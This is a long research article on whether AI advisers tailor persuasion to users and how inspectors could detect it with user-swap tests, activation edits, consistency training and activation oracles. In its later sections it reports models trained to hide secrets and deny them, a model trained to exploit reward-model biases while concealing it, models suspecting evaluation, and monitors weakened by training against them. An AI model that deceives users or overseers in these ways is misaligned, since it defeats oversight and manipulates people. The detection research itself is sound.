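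Two of the persuasion strategies depended on knowing the listener. In moral reframing, the model tied its case to the person's moral values. In deep canvassing, it drew out the person's views before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

### Persuasion without a profile

If personal data add so little, something else must make these models persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers instructed the models to supply information and did not test personal data.

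The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. A model wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction changed length and speed together, and the 89% is a correlation, so the study doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But personal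 data can't explain the advantage, because the models had none to begin with.

The researchers suggest several reasons why more claims might help. One is that a listener who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one that suits her. If so, sending many claims can substitute for knowing the listener. An adviser could send Ruth and Colin the same 37 claims without working out that she worries about her grandchildren and he likes figures, because each would probably find a claim that suited them.

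When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who consults the same adviser every week might be affected differently, but the study didn't test repeated conversations.

### Reactions instead of a profile

The personal data in the experiments above all came from questionnaires. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead used body measurements taken during the conversation. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, with an instruction to infer their state and choose its tone accordingly. Participants didn't know about this in the first two conversations.

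When the sensing was on but hidden, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when sensing was on. Their opinions moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with sensing on, compared with 26% of those with sensing off.

On a scale with six steps, 0.57 points is about 10% of the range, while the gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments was 0.43% of the range. The smaller study's estimate is much less precise, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 18%.

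Turning the sensing off removed both the readings and the instruction to adapt, so the instruction could have caused the difference. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart readings. The researchers could have tested this by giving the chatbot somebody else's readings, but they didn't.

### Why the results differ

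| Experiment | What the model knew about the listener | Format | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic data, supplied | Debate | Human debaters | Better with the data, about equal without |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal data, supplied | Political messages | Generic messages | Little gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions and demographic data, supplied | Conversation | The same models without the data | 0.43 points more out of 100 |
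| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size, sensed | Spoken conversation | The same model without readings or instruction | 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Nothing supplied | Conversation | Debaters and canvassers | 4.6 to 5.9 points more out of 100 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Beating a human debater or a weak generic message is easier than beating a language model that already argues well. The studies with the strongest comparisons, by Hackenburg and his colleagues, found the smallest gains from tailoring.

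The kind of data the model has about the listener also matters. Malone and colleagues found that demographics predict people's opinions poorly. None of the large experiments gave the model information about what the listener feared or whether he checked what he read.

The format, conversation or single message, may matter more than either. A model can build a picture of the user as they talk, even without supplied data. The 0.43 points measure what a file of personal data adds to what the model has already inferred from the conversation, not how much those inferences contribute. They might contribute nothing, or they might partly explain why conversations persuade better than single messages.

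Nobody seems to have tested this by removing the inferred traits from a model's activations while it argues with real people.

### What follows for inspection

On present evidence, most of a model's persuasive power doesn't depend on a profile of the listener. An inspector who finds that a model hasn't tailored its argument has ruled out only one kind of influence, and probably not the strongest. The inspector still has to check the number, selection and accuracy of the model's claims separately. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

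Tailoring can have a small average effect and still be harmful, because the effect may be concentrated in a few people. If knowing the listener's weaknesses moved 2% of people by 20 points and everyone else by nothing, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the 2025 experiments found. There is no evidence that the gain in those experiments came from a susceptible few, but an average can't rule it out, and Williams and colleagues' experiment produced a model that did concentrate its influence on such people.

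It makes sense, then, to concentrate inspection on the people tailoring could hurt most. Jiang and colleagues recommend something similar for their classifiers, which missed exploitation most often when the customer really was vulnerable. They suggest requiring less evidence to flag replies to people who are in distress or short of money, or having a person review those replies.

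## Testing an adviser's argument for tailoring, step by step

Suppose an inspector suspects that the adviser frightened Ruth, the retired schoolteacher who asked how much weight to give people in the distant future. The inspector can keep Ruth's question the same, change what the model represents about Ruth, and compare the answers. This is the user-swap test, and it has five steps:

1. Read the user model at the point where the answer begins.
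2. Separate the traits that bear on the question from those that don't.
3. Change one irrelevant trait in the activations and leave the conversation alone.
4. Have the model answer many times, with and without the change.
5. Compare the conclusions, facts and emotional appeals, and check that any difference exceeds the ordinary variation between answers.

This procedure combines methods from published research, but nobody appears to have published a run of the full test on persuasive advice. Jaipersaud and colleagues studied persuasion, but they only read the listener's traits from the model's activations and did not change them. Yan and colleagues did change the activations, but they studied film recommendations.

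In the closest match to the full test, a study of refusals, Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and changed only the intent that the model attributed to the user. Moving it from adversarial towards benign lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, and changing the gender that the model attributed to the user had no more effect than the random changes. The drop therefore didn't come simply from disturbing the network.

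### What the test measures

A language model rarely gives the same answer twice, so the test has to compare averages. Let $q$ be the question and the conversation around it, $Y$ an answer that the model generates, and $U$ the model's representation of the user. The inspector sets $U$ to one of two user models, $a$ or $b$, which should differ in a single trait. She also needs a score $f$ that turns an answer into a number, such as 1 if it concludes that future people count as much as we do and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the swap is

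$$D_f(q;\,a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(Y) \mid q,\ \mathrm{do}(U=a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(Y) \mid q,\ \mathrm{do}(U=b)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the answers the model might generate, and "do" means that the inspector imposed the user model. If she only compared anxious users with calm ones, their different messages could explain the difference in the answers.

She estimates $D_f$ from $n$ answers under each user model. If $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$ are the shares of answers that score 1, then

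$$\hat D_f = \hat p_a - \hat p_b, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_b(1-\hat p_b)}{n}}$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the error from sampling a limited number of answers. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The choice of $a$ and $b$ determines what the test can show. If the inspector makes the model represent Ruth as extremely anxious for $a$ and extremely calm for $b$, she learns whether the adviser *would* tailor its argument to anxiety. To learn whether it did so for Ruth, the inspector must set $a$ to the user model she found and $b$ to the same user model with the anxiety neutralised.

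### Reading the traits and changing one

The inspector takes her reading at the last token before the reply, because later activations also reflect the adviser's own words. Once the adviser has written something frightening, a probe may register fear regardless of who the user is. She can use a probe to check for traits she already suspects and a decoder to look for others. A wrong reading wastes some computation, but she doesn't accuse the adviser of anything unless steps 3 to 5 show an effect.

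She should sort the traits before she sees any swapped answers, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a trait was relevant. For Ruth's question, her anxiety is the obvious trait to test. Her faith is a poor first choice, because it might give her reasons of her own.

For step 3, ordinary steering leaves the inspector to decide how hard to push. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a method that sets the amount automatically. They averaged a model's activations for two groups, such as men and women, and took the direction between the averages. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

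$$x' = x - \big(\langle x, u\rangle - m\big)\,u, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

Here $x$ is an activation list, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the two group averages. If anxious users averaged 3 along the direction and calm users averaged −1, the edit would set every user's value along it to 1.

Karvonen and Marks tested the method on models that screened job applicants. Simple instructions against bias worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details about the company or told the models to be highly selective, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The midpoint edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. The researchers found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, so a direction doesn't have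 to come from the conversation being tested. But the bias appeared only in realistic settings, which is a reason to test Ruth's actual conversation rather than a summary of it.

### Comparing many answers

Yan and colleagues turned off the randomness in their models, so each conversation produced a single list of films. That works for an average over 50 conversations, but to judge one conversation, the inspector needs many answers generated at the randomness setting real users get.

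*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a general way to compare two sets of answers. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) had already set out the method in four steps. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the test estimates how far the answers have shifted and whether sampling alone could account for the shift. This can detect changes that nobody thought to look for. But simpler vocabulary might produce a shift just as a missing fact would, so the inspector also needs separate scores for the conclusion, the facts and the appeals. Whoever assigns those scores shouldn't know which answers came from which user model.

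Opposite effects can cancel out if the inspector averages results across many questions. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cue that pushes a model towards an answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half. The average difference is zero, although the cue changed every answer. An adviser could produce the same pattern by frightening anxious people towards whichever conclusion it was defending.

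Imran and colleagues therefore also count how many questions switch in each direction. If the model answers each version only once, this count includes switches due to chance. A model that answers yes half the time regardless of the cue will appear to switch on half the questions. The inspector therefore needs to know how often the answers switch when she runs the same version twice.

### Ruth's conversation with invented numbers

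The numbers in this example are invented. A probe on the adviser's activations gives an 88% chance that Ruth is anxious, and a decoder, without being prompted about anxiety, describes a worried grandmother. The inspector generates 200 answers with the activations unchanged, 200 with the anxiety moved to the midpoint, and 200 with a random change of the same size. A judge scores all 600 without knowing which group each answer came from.

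| Share of answers that | As found | Anxiety at midpoint | Random change | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclude that future people count as much as we do | 71% | 52% | 69% | +19 points |
| Mention how little we know about the distant future | 38% | 64% | 40% | −26 points |
| Ask Ruth to imagine a descendant suffering | 46% | 12% | 43% | +34 points |
| Explain technical terms | 81% | 79% | 82% | +2 points |

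For the conclusion, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

so the effect of 0.19 is about four standard errors. The effects on the missing fact and the imagined descendant are larger still, at more than five and about eight. Because the inspector tested four scores, each has more chances to produce a fluke, and a cautious threshold would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of two. Three of the four effects pass it easily. With only 20 answers in each group, the 19-point difference would have been little more than one standard error, and she could have concluded nothing from it.

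The random change hardly affected the answers, so the result doesn't come merely from editing the activations. She could strengthen this check by trying 99 random directions. The anxiety edit would have only a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of them by luck. She could also edit a trait that shouldn't matter, such as Ruth's continent, because a random direction may not correspond to anything the network uses. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar standard when they compared each famous user with the spread among 70 ordinary ones.

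In this example, the model's picture of Ruth as anxious made it leave out an opposing consideration, add a frightening image and reach one conclusion more often. If only the last row had changed, the inspector would have found an adviser that explains its terms to nervous people, which is harmless. The inspector should also decide beforehand how large an effect matters, because with 20,000 answers in each group she could detect a one-point difference, which is too small to matter to Ruth.

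### When the edit itself causes the difference

Most of what can go wrong is in step 3. An edit aimed at one trait often changes others, as Holmov and colleagues' edits did. If the anxiety edit also made the model represent Ruth as better educated, the change in her education might explain why more answers mentioned uncertainty. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by removing from each direction the part that it shared with another trait's direction:

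$$v_{\text{anxious}}' = v_{\text{anxious}} - \langle v_{\text{anxious}},\, w\rangle\, w$$

where $w$ is the other trait's direction, scaled to length 1. This works only for overlaps the inspector has thought of, and it didn't reliably protect the other trait in their experiments. She should therefore read all the traits again after the edit and run a separate swap on any that moved.

An edit can also produce activations that the network never produces on its own, which may make the text odd. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero instead of to the midpoint, some models, such as Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. Yan and colleagues measured the damage with a general knowledge test. Removing a direction exactly left scores within 0.6 points of normal, while their strongest edit, which reversed the signal, lowered them by up to 2.8 points. The inspector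 should use the smallest edit that changes the reading. If the judge discards garbled answers, the inspector should report how many it discarded from each group, because discarding more from one group could itself create a difference between them.

The edit may also miss what it was meant to remove. Yan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the combined effect of two demographic hints on a model's activations from the effect of each hint alone. The fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, when the separate effects came from the same conversation, but only about 0.10 when they came from a different one. A direction averaged over many anxious people may therefore capture only a small part of how the model represents Ruth's anxiety. The researchers also didn't check whether a probe could still recover the trait after the edit. If the edit leaves the adviser's argument unchanged, the inspector has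 only weak evidence that the argument wasn't tailored.

Replacing Ruth's whole user vector with an average one, which seems simpler, would change her gender as well as her anxiety, because Holmov and colleagues' average user was male. The midpoint method is meant to change only one trait. Neither the average user nor a half-anxious Ruth is a neutral listener, but the formula doesn't need one because it can compare any two users. The inspector still has to judge which answer, if either, was fair.

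### Changing the text instead

An inspector without access to the network can run an easier version of the test by changing the cues in the conversation. For example, she might delete Ruth's remark about lying awake thinking about her grandchildren and see whether the argument changes. This test, which Zhong and colleagues used in their identity experiments, works on any model she can query, including closed ones. It also avoids unnatural activations, because the network computes its activations from the edited text in the usual way.

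The result depends on which cues she changes. When Zhong and colleagues presented the user as Amanda Askell with her published email address, Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 11 points less often than it did for an ordinary user. With an address they made up from her name and employer, the difference was only 3.3 points.

The test is harder when a cue is also part of what the adviser has to answer. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a study of how models adapt their persuasion to the listener, describes a client who objects that protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The persuader model infers that this client responds to practical points and stops arguing from abstract principles. If the inspector deleted the remark to hide the client's preference for practical points, she would also delete the objection. The argument would then change because the adviser no longer had that objection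 to answer, which isn't evidence of tailoring.

Sometimes there is no single cue to delete, because models can infer traits from a person's writing style, which is spread over everything she writes. The inspector could have another model paraphrase all of Ruth's messages in a flat style, but this might change their meaning. Reading and editing the activations is most useful here, because it leaves her text unchanged.

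Karvonen and Marks's experiment with colleges shows what the inside test can add. They took anonymised CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. This biased the models' decisions, but the models' written reasoning justified them in neutral-sounding terms. An outside test can show that the college mattered, but not whether the cause was race or something else, such as prestige or location. When the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had learned from data unrelated to colleges, the bias fell sharply. This is good evidence that much of the effect involved race, although the direction might also have carried some information about prestige, which could explain part of the drop.

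| | Outside test | Inside test |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector needs | Permission to query the model | Access to its activations |
| What she changes | Words that suggest a trait | The model's representation of the trait |
| What else may change | The content of the question | Other traits, or the fluency of the answer |
| Where it works best | Names, employers and other removable cues | Traits inferred from style or from essential content |

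It makes sense to start with the outside test and use the inside test where the text can't be changed cleanly or the cause is in doubt. If both show the same effect, a shared mistake is less likely because the tests have different weaknesses. If only the outside test shows an effect, the adviser may be responding to the topic rather than the person, or the inside edit may have missed the trait. If only the inside test shows an effect, the rewritten text may still have contained signs of the trait, or the edit may have disturbed something else.

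### How many alerts would be right

An inspector who runs the test on thousands of conversations has the same problem with false alarms as an automatic monitor. At the rates used earlier for the monitor (1% of conversations tailored, 90% of those detected and 5% of the rest wrongly flagged), 10,000 conversations would produce 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of tailored conversations, $s$ the detection rate and $r$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

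$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) r} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

These rates are invented too, since nobody has measured them for this kind of test. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Approach | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 10,000 conversations once | 90 | 495 | 15% |
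| Use a stricter threshold, with 80% detection and 1% false alarms | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Test the flagged conversations again with the original threshold | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Test only 1,000 conversations in which 10% are tailored | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The second round of testing helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first round's. Fresh answers correct for bad luck in sampling, but if the anxiety edit always disturbs the model's picture of the user's education, both rounds will produce the same false alert. An outside test would be a better second round because it doesn't depend on the edit.

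To concentrate on certain conversations, the inspector needs some idea of where tailoring is common. The inspector might begin with distressed users, or with advisers whose owners gain from a particular answer. The 1% rate may also be far off. Wei and colleagues point out that studies disagree about whether tailored messages persuade better than strong generic ones. An adviser trained to persuade might therefore not learn to tailor often. If the rate were 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

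Testing many traits makes false alarms more common. If each of ten traits has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of conversations without tailoring will trigger at least one. The inspector can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for each trait, but she will then need more answers to detect the same effect. At 600 answers per trait, testing even one trait in all 10,000 conversations would take six million answers. A lightweight classifier that reads the text or the activations would have to choose which conversations get the full test, and the test would miss any tailored conversation the classifier did not select.

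### Training the adviser to answer alike

A developer can also try to prevent tailoring through consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) paired ordinary questions with versions in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer. The training target was the model's own response to the ordinary question, so nobody had to write ideal answers.

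They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training, which other researchers had introduced, teaches the model to give its clean answer when it receives the version with the cue. Activation consistency training, their own method, makes the activations alike and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

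Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without noticeably reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Before settling on the activation method, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean prompt's activations into a run with the cue. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the rate of resisting the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%, while training the model to do the same by itself raised it to 64%. Copying could also serve as step 3 of the user-swap test, since the copied activations come from a real prompt, but it requires a clean version of the conversation.

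In Gemma 3 4B, the training that targeted answers reduced sycophancy but made the activations for the two prompts less alike. So a probe might still read a trait clearly after the trait has stopped affecting the answers, and only a swap would show that it had stopped.

Full consistency would be too much for an adviser. If it had to give Ruth and Colin identical answers, it couldn't shorten Ruth's or use examples that suit her. Imran and colleagues' method, rate matching, applies only to behaviour that the developer chooses. The model answers each version of a question many times, and an algorithm gives each answer the reward

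$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,(T - p_x)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer shows the chosen behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $p_x$ is how often the behaviour occurs with this version, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target rate. Suppose the model adopts the user's wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue then gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, which pushes the 40% down towards 5%.

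A developer could choose failing to mention how uncertain the future is as the behaviour, and leave the adviser free to vary its vocabulary. The target can also be the average rate of that behaviour across users, so the method doesn't need a clean prompt or a neutral user. The method is well suited to distinguishing legitimate adaptation from tailored influence, but Imran and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B.

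They also found that training on whole answers had the side effect of making both models less likely to mention the cue, even on questions where the cue still changed their answer. Rate matching mostly avoided this, although it did make GPT OSS less likely to mention the cue it had been trained on. The side effect matters to inspectors because an adviser could learn to stop writing that Ruth seems worried while continuing to exploit her worry.

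Consistency training also relies on the model's clean answers being good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored), but they reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of runs. Activation consistency training increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. These models were already sycophantic, so their clean answers often contained the fault the training was supposed to remove. The increase was large in base models but almost absent in models already trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what the public uses. Still, if an adviser already frightened most of its users, consistency training could teach it to frighten all of them, and the user-swap test would then find no difference between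 Ruth and Colin.

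## Influence that inspecting the user model would miss

An adviser can steer people without an inspector finding anything wrong in its user model, for example by frightening every user alike. Better readings of the user model would expose some of this influence, but to find the rest, the inspector has to look elsewhere.

### Arguments that work on nearly everyone

A model can influence a user without knowing anything about them. Most people react to a vivid image of a suffering child, and few can check dozens of claims in the middle of a conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models with no personal data were more persuasive than expert debaters. A probe on such a model could correctly show that the model had inferred nothing useful about the user, and so miss the influence.

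A model may also shape its answers to suit a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, rather than the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to write answers that reward models score highly. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so. A model that acted on the preference about doctors might not advise a sick person to see one, whatever it had inferred about her.

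Reading activations did expose this model, but the useful readings were about its motive, not its users. An AI agent using a natural language autoencoder traced the odd behaviour to known biases of reward models, without access to the training data. Descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes the invented study. Those from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual quirks but not the reason for them.

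The best reply to this objection is that untailored influence is easier to catch by other means. If everyone gets the same misleading argument, one expert can refute it for everyone, but a tailored argument may have only one reader. Inspecting the user model is therefore most useful for arguments that critics are least likely to see, but it can't replace ordinary criticism.

### Tailoring outside the model

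Suppose a company's software infers from Ruth's stored profile that she worries about her family, then adds an instruction telling the adviser to use family examples and sound urgent. The adviser can follow that instruction without representing Ruth as anxious, so a probe for anxiety may detect nothing.

The adviser might also write a dozen answers and let another program choose among them, as in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. In a system with several agents, one could select the facts for Ruth and pass them to an adviser that summarises them faithfully.

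When the stored profile is part of the model's input, a decoder may recover it from the activations, but an inspector with access to the activations can usually read the input too, which is quicker and more reliable. She should ask for everything the model received and for a record of any step that chose among its answers. She can then run the outside version of the user-swap test on the whole product, replacing Ruth's stored profile with Colin's and keeping the conversation the same. This test can detect tailoring anywhere in the system, but it requires the company's cooperation or a set of test accounts with different histories.

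### Traits with no probe and no name

Probes need labelled traits, but a system that has talked to millions of people might learn to recognise a trait that no psychologist has described. For example, it might learn that a certain way of phrasing questions identifies people who accept a claim the third time they hear it. This problem gets worse the more perceptive the system is compared with its inspectors, because they won't know which traits to look for.

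Decoders that work without a question help somewhat. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions can include a trait nobody asked about, as happened with the supposed Russian speaker. But the descriptions are limited to existing words, and they could leave out a trait that has no name.

Huang and colleagues tested their dictionary of concepts by adding a known concept to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and examining the 16 closest dictionary entries. At least one was reliably related to the concept, but others were not. For example, one entry that came up for "betrayal" had a description about the word "functionality" in web forums. All 58 concepts in the test also had names, so the test did not cover how the dictionary would handle a concept without one.

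The inspector can compare answers without having a name for the trait. She can replace the model's whole representation of Ruth with its representation of Colin and ask the question again. If the conclusion changes by more than chance would explain, something about the user probably changed it. She can then find the direction in the activations that best separates people who get one conclusion from people who get the other, neutralise it, and see whether the difference disappears.

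Whether the inspector needs to name the trait depends on the question. Hardly anything about Ruth could justify hiding from her how little we know about the distant future, so that omission is suspicious whatever trait caused it. But if Ruth had asked whether to change jobs, the trait might justify different advice, and the inspector couldn't judge that without knowing what the trait was. The search also needs enough people with the trait, because swapping random pairs will almost never reveal a trait that only one user in 10,000 has.

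### A model that knows the user's gender and denies it

A model might act on an assumption about its user and deny having made it. To test whether inspectors could catch this, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built models that keep secrets (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man.

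Each version learned from 500 questions where the user's gender is relevant to the answer. When someone asks how much iron a person with their characteristics needs, for example, the training answer is 18 mg a day for the female version and 8 mg for the male one. Another 150 examples taught the model to say, when asked, that it can't determine the user's gender.

The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because a model trained on very few examples can develop exaggerated patterns in its activations that make a secret unrealistically easy to read. They had skipped this step in an earlier draft, and the reading tools had looked too effective on another of their models.

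The researchers checked that the models had learned the secret by asking them 400 two-choice questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The models did about as well as the original Gemma did when its prompt stated the user's gender.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, played the auditor. It knew that the other model had been trained to know the user's gender, and it had to guess which gender from a single exchange, with or without help from a tool. Two of the tools read activations:

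- The **logit lens** applies the network's final step to a middle layer, which gives the words the network is leaning towards at that point.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks activations down into a fixed dictionary of features, each with a short description.

Two other methods need only text. With a prefill, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is". With user-persona sampling, they have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. They used these two methods only when the prompt asked for the secret directly.

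| What the auditor had | Correct on everyday questions | Correct when the user asked for the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 52% | 50% |
| Logit lens | 68% | 66% |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 85% | 87% |
| Prefill | not used | 95% |
| User-persona sampling | not used | 98% |

When the sparse autoencoder descriptions came from the original Gemma, the auditor was right only 50% of the time on everyday questions, so the tool was detecting something that training had added.

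The text-only tricks worked best and also take the least effort. A prefill had also worked on LLaMa2Chat-13B. An inspector who suspects a denial should try a prefill before more complex methods.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried another way of reading the same gender models. An activation oracle is a question-answering decoder like the one Choi and colleagues built for user traits, but trained on more varied tasks. Its roughly one million training examples include questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks where it predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives.

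Software adds each saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling lets the oracle read activations from different layers without separate adjustments for each.

The oracle identified the secret gender 97.0% of the time, about as often as the auditor did with the best text-only trick. Given activations from only the last ten tokens, it was right 99.5% of the time, but an inspector who didn't already know the answers would have had no way to pick those tokens.

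The oracle had some advantages, since its training included questions about whether a text concerned a man or a woman, and the researchers used a separate set of prompts to choose the better of two wordings. But the oracle had never received activations from a secret-keeping model, and it can't have worked out the answer from the conversation alone, because nothing in the user's messages revealed their gender.

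Cywiński and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without ever revealing what they said. This model is relevant to tailoring through hidden instructions. The instructions were typically about style, such as replying with great excitement. The oracle scored 59% at recovering them, and the best earlier method that reads activations scored 52%. Prefills and user-persona sampling both scored above 95%.

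The oracle did much worse when the hidden knowledge differed from person to person. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 people, such as their favourite food and sport, then gave the models only an introduction like "My name is Maria Silva". The open models could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly, but the oracle recovered only about 14% from their activations. It recovered 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

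This is closer to the information an adviser might hold about its clients than a single gender for everybody. The low scores may not be due entirely to the oracle, because a model can process Maria's name without retrieving her favourite food. But an inspector would face the same difficulty if she read the activations before the adviser had used the information.

### When a clean reading is a failed reading

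*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested publicly released oracles on unfamiliar tasks. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, or confidently false when the researchers pushed for details. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs nearby words from the activations and bases its answer on them. An inspector may learn no more from such an oracle than from reading the conversation.

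*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some failures were due to where the threshold for answering "Yes" was set. Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when a sycophantic case and an honest one were paired at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83% of the time. An inspector who looked only at the oracle's answers could have cleared conversations that looked suspicious from its probabilities.

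Bauer and colleagues raised the oracle's average score on a set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, by training it on better questions and feeding it activations from several layers. It still frequently invented details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree on it. For a model hiding a secret word, this raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 94%, but it left an answer in only 19% of cases. When the samples disagree, the inspector learns nothing about whether there is a secret.

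A reading can also miss something because it is taken at the wrong tokens. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each reply, and the suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the replies.

An adviser that recognises a test might also treat an invented Ruth fairly and a real one badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations. In seven of them, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was being tested, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it suspected this in more than 5% of transcripts. More realistic prompts tended to reduce this suspicion, which is a good reason to run the user-swap test on real conversations where privacy allows.

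### How natural the built cases are

The gender models differ from a real adviser in ways that mostly make the secret easier to find. Each treats all its users as one gender, so the tools recovered a fixed assumption rather than an inference about a particular person. There were only two possible answers, and the auditor knew what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues add that their secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning. If a secret emerged over long and varied training, the network might represent it in a more scattered way that is harder to read.

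The nearest examples in ordinary models are milder and did not require the model to lie. LLaMa2Chat-13B declined to guess the user's gender, although a probe could read it from the model's activations. Zhong and colleagues found that answers changed with the user's identity, but that identity seldom appeared in the written reasoning.

Huang and colleagues got false explanations from a model that nobody had trained to keep secrets. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers it couldn't work out, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. Decoders reading its activations were much more likely to mention the hint than the model was. However, the word "top-secret" may have prompted the false explanations, and the model was hiding the answer to a maths question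 rather than a belief about its user.

No one seems to have caught an ordinary model exploiting a belief about its user, denying it, and maintaining the denial when its answer is prefilled. Development practices could make such a model more likely. For example, training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because hiding the signs of a behaviour may earn the same reward as stopping it. Developers can reduce this risk by using the readings only for inspection, not training.

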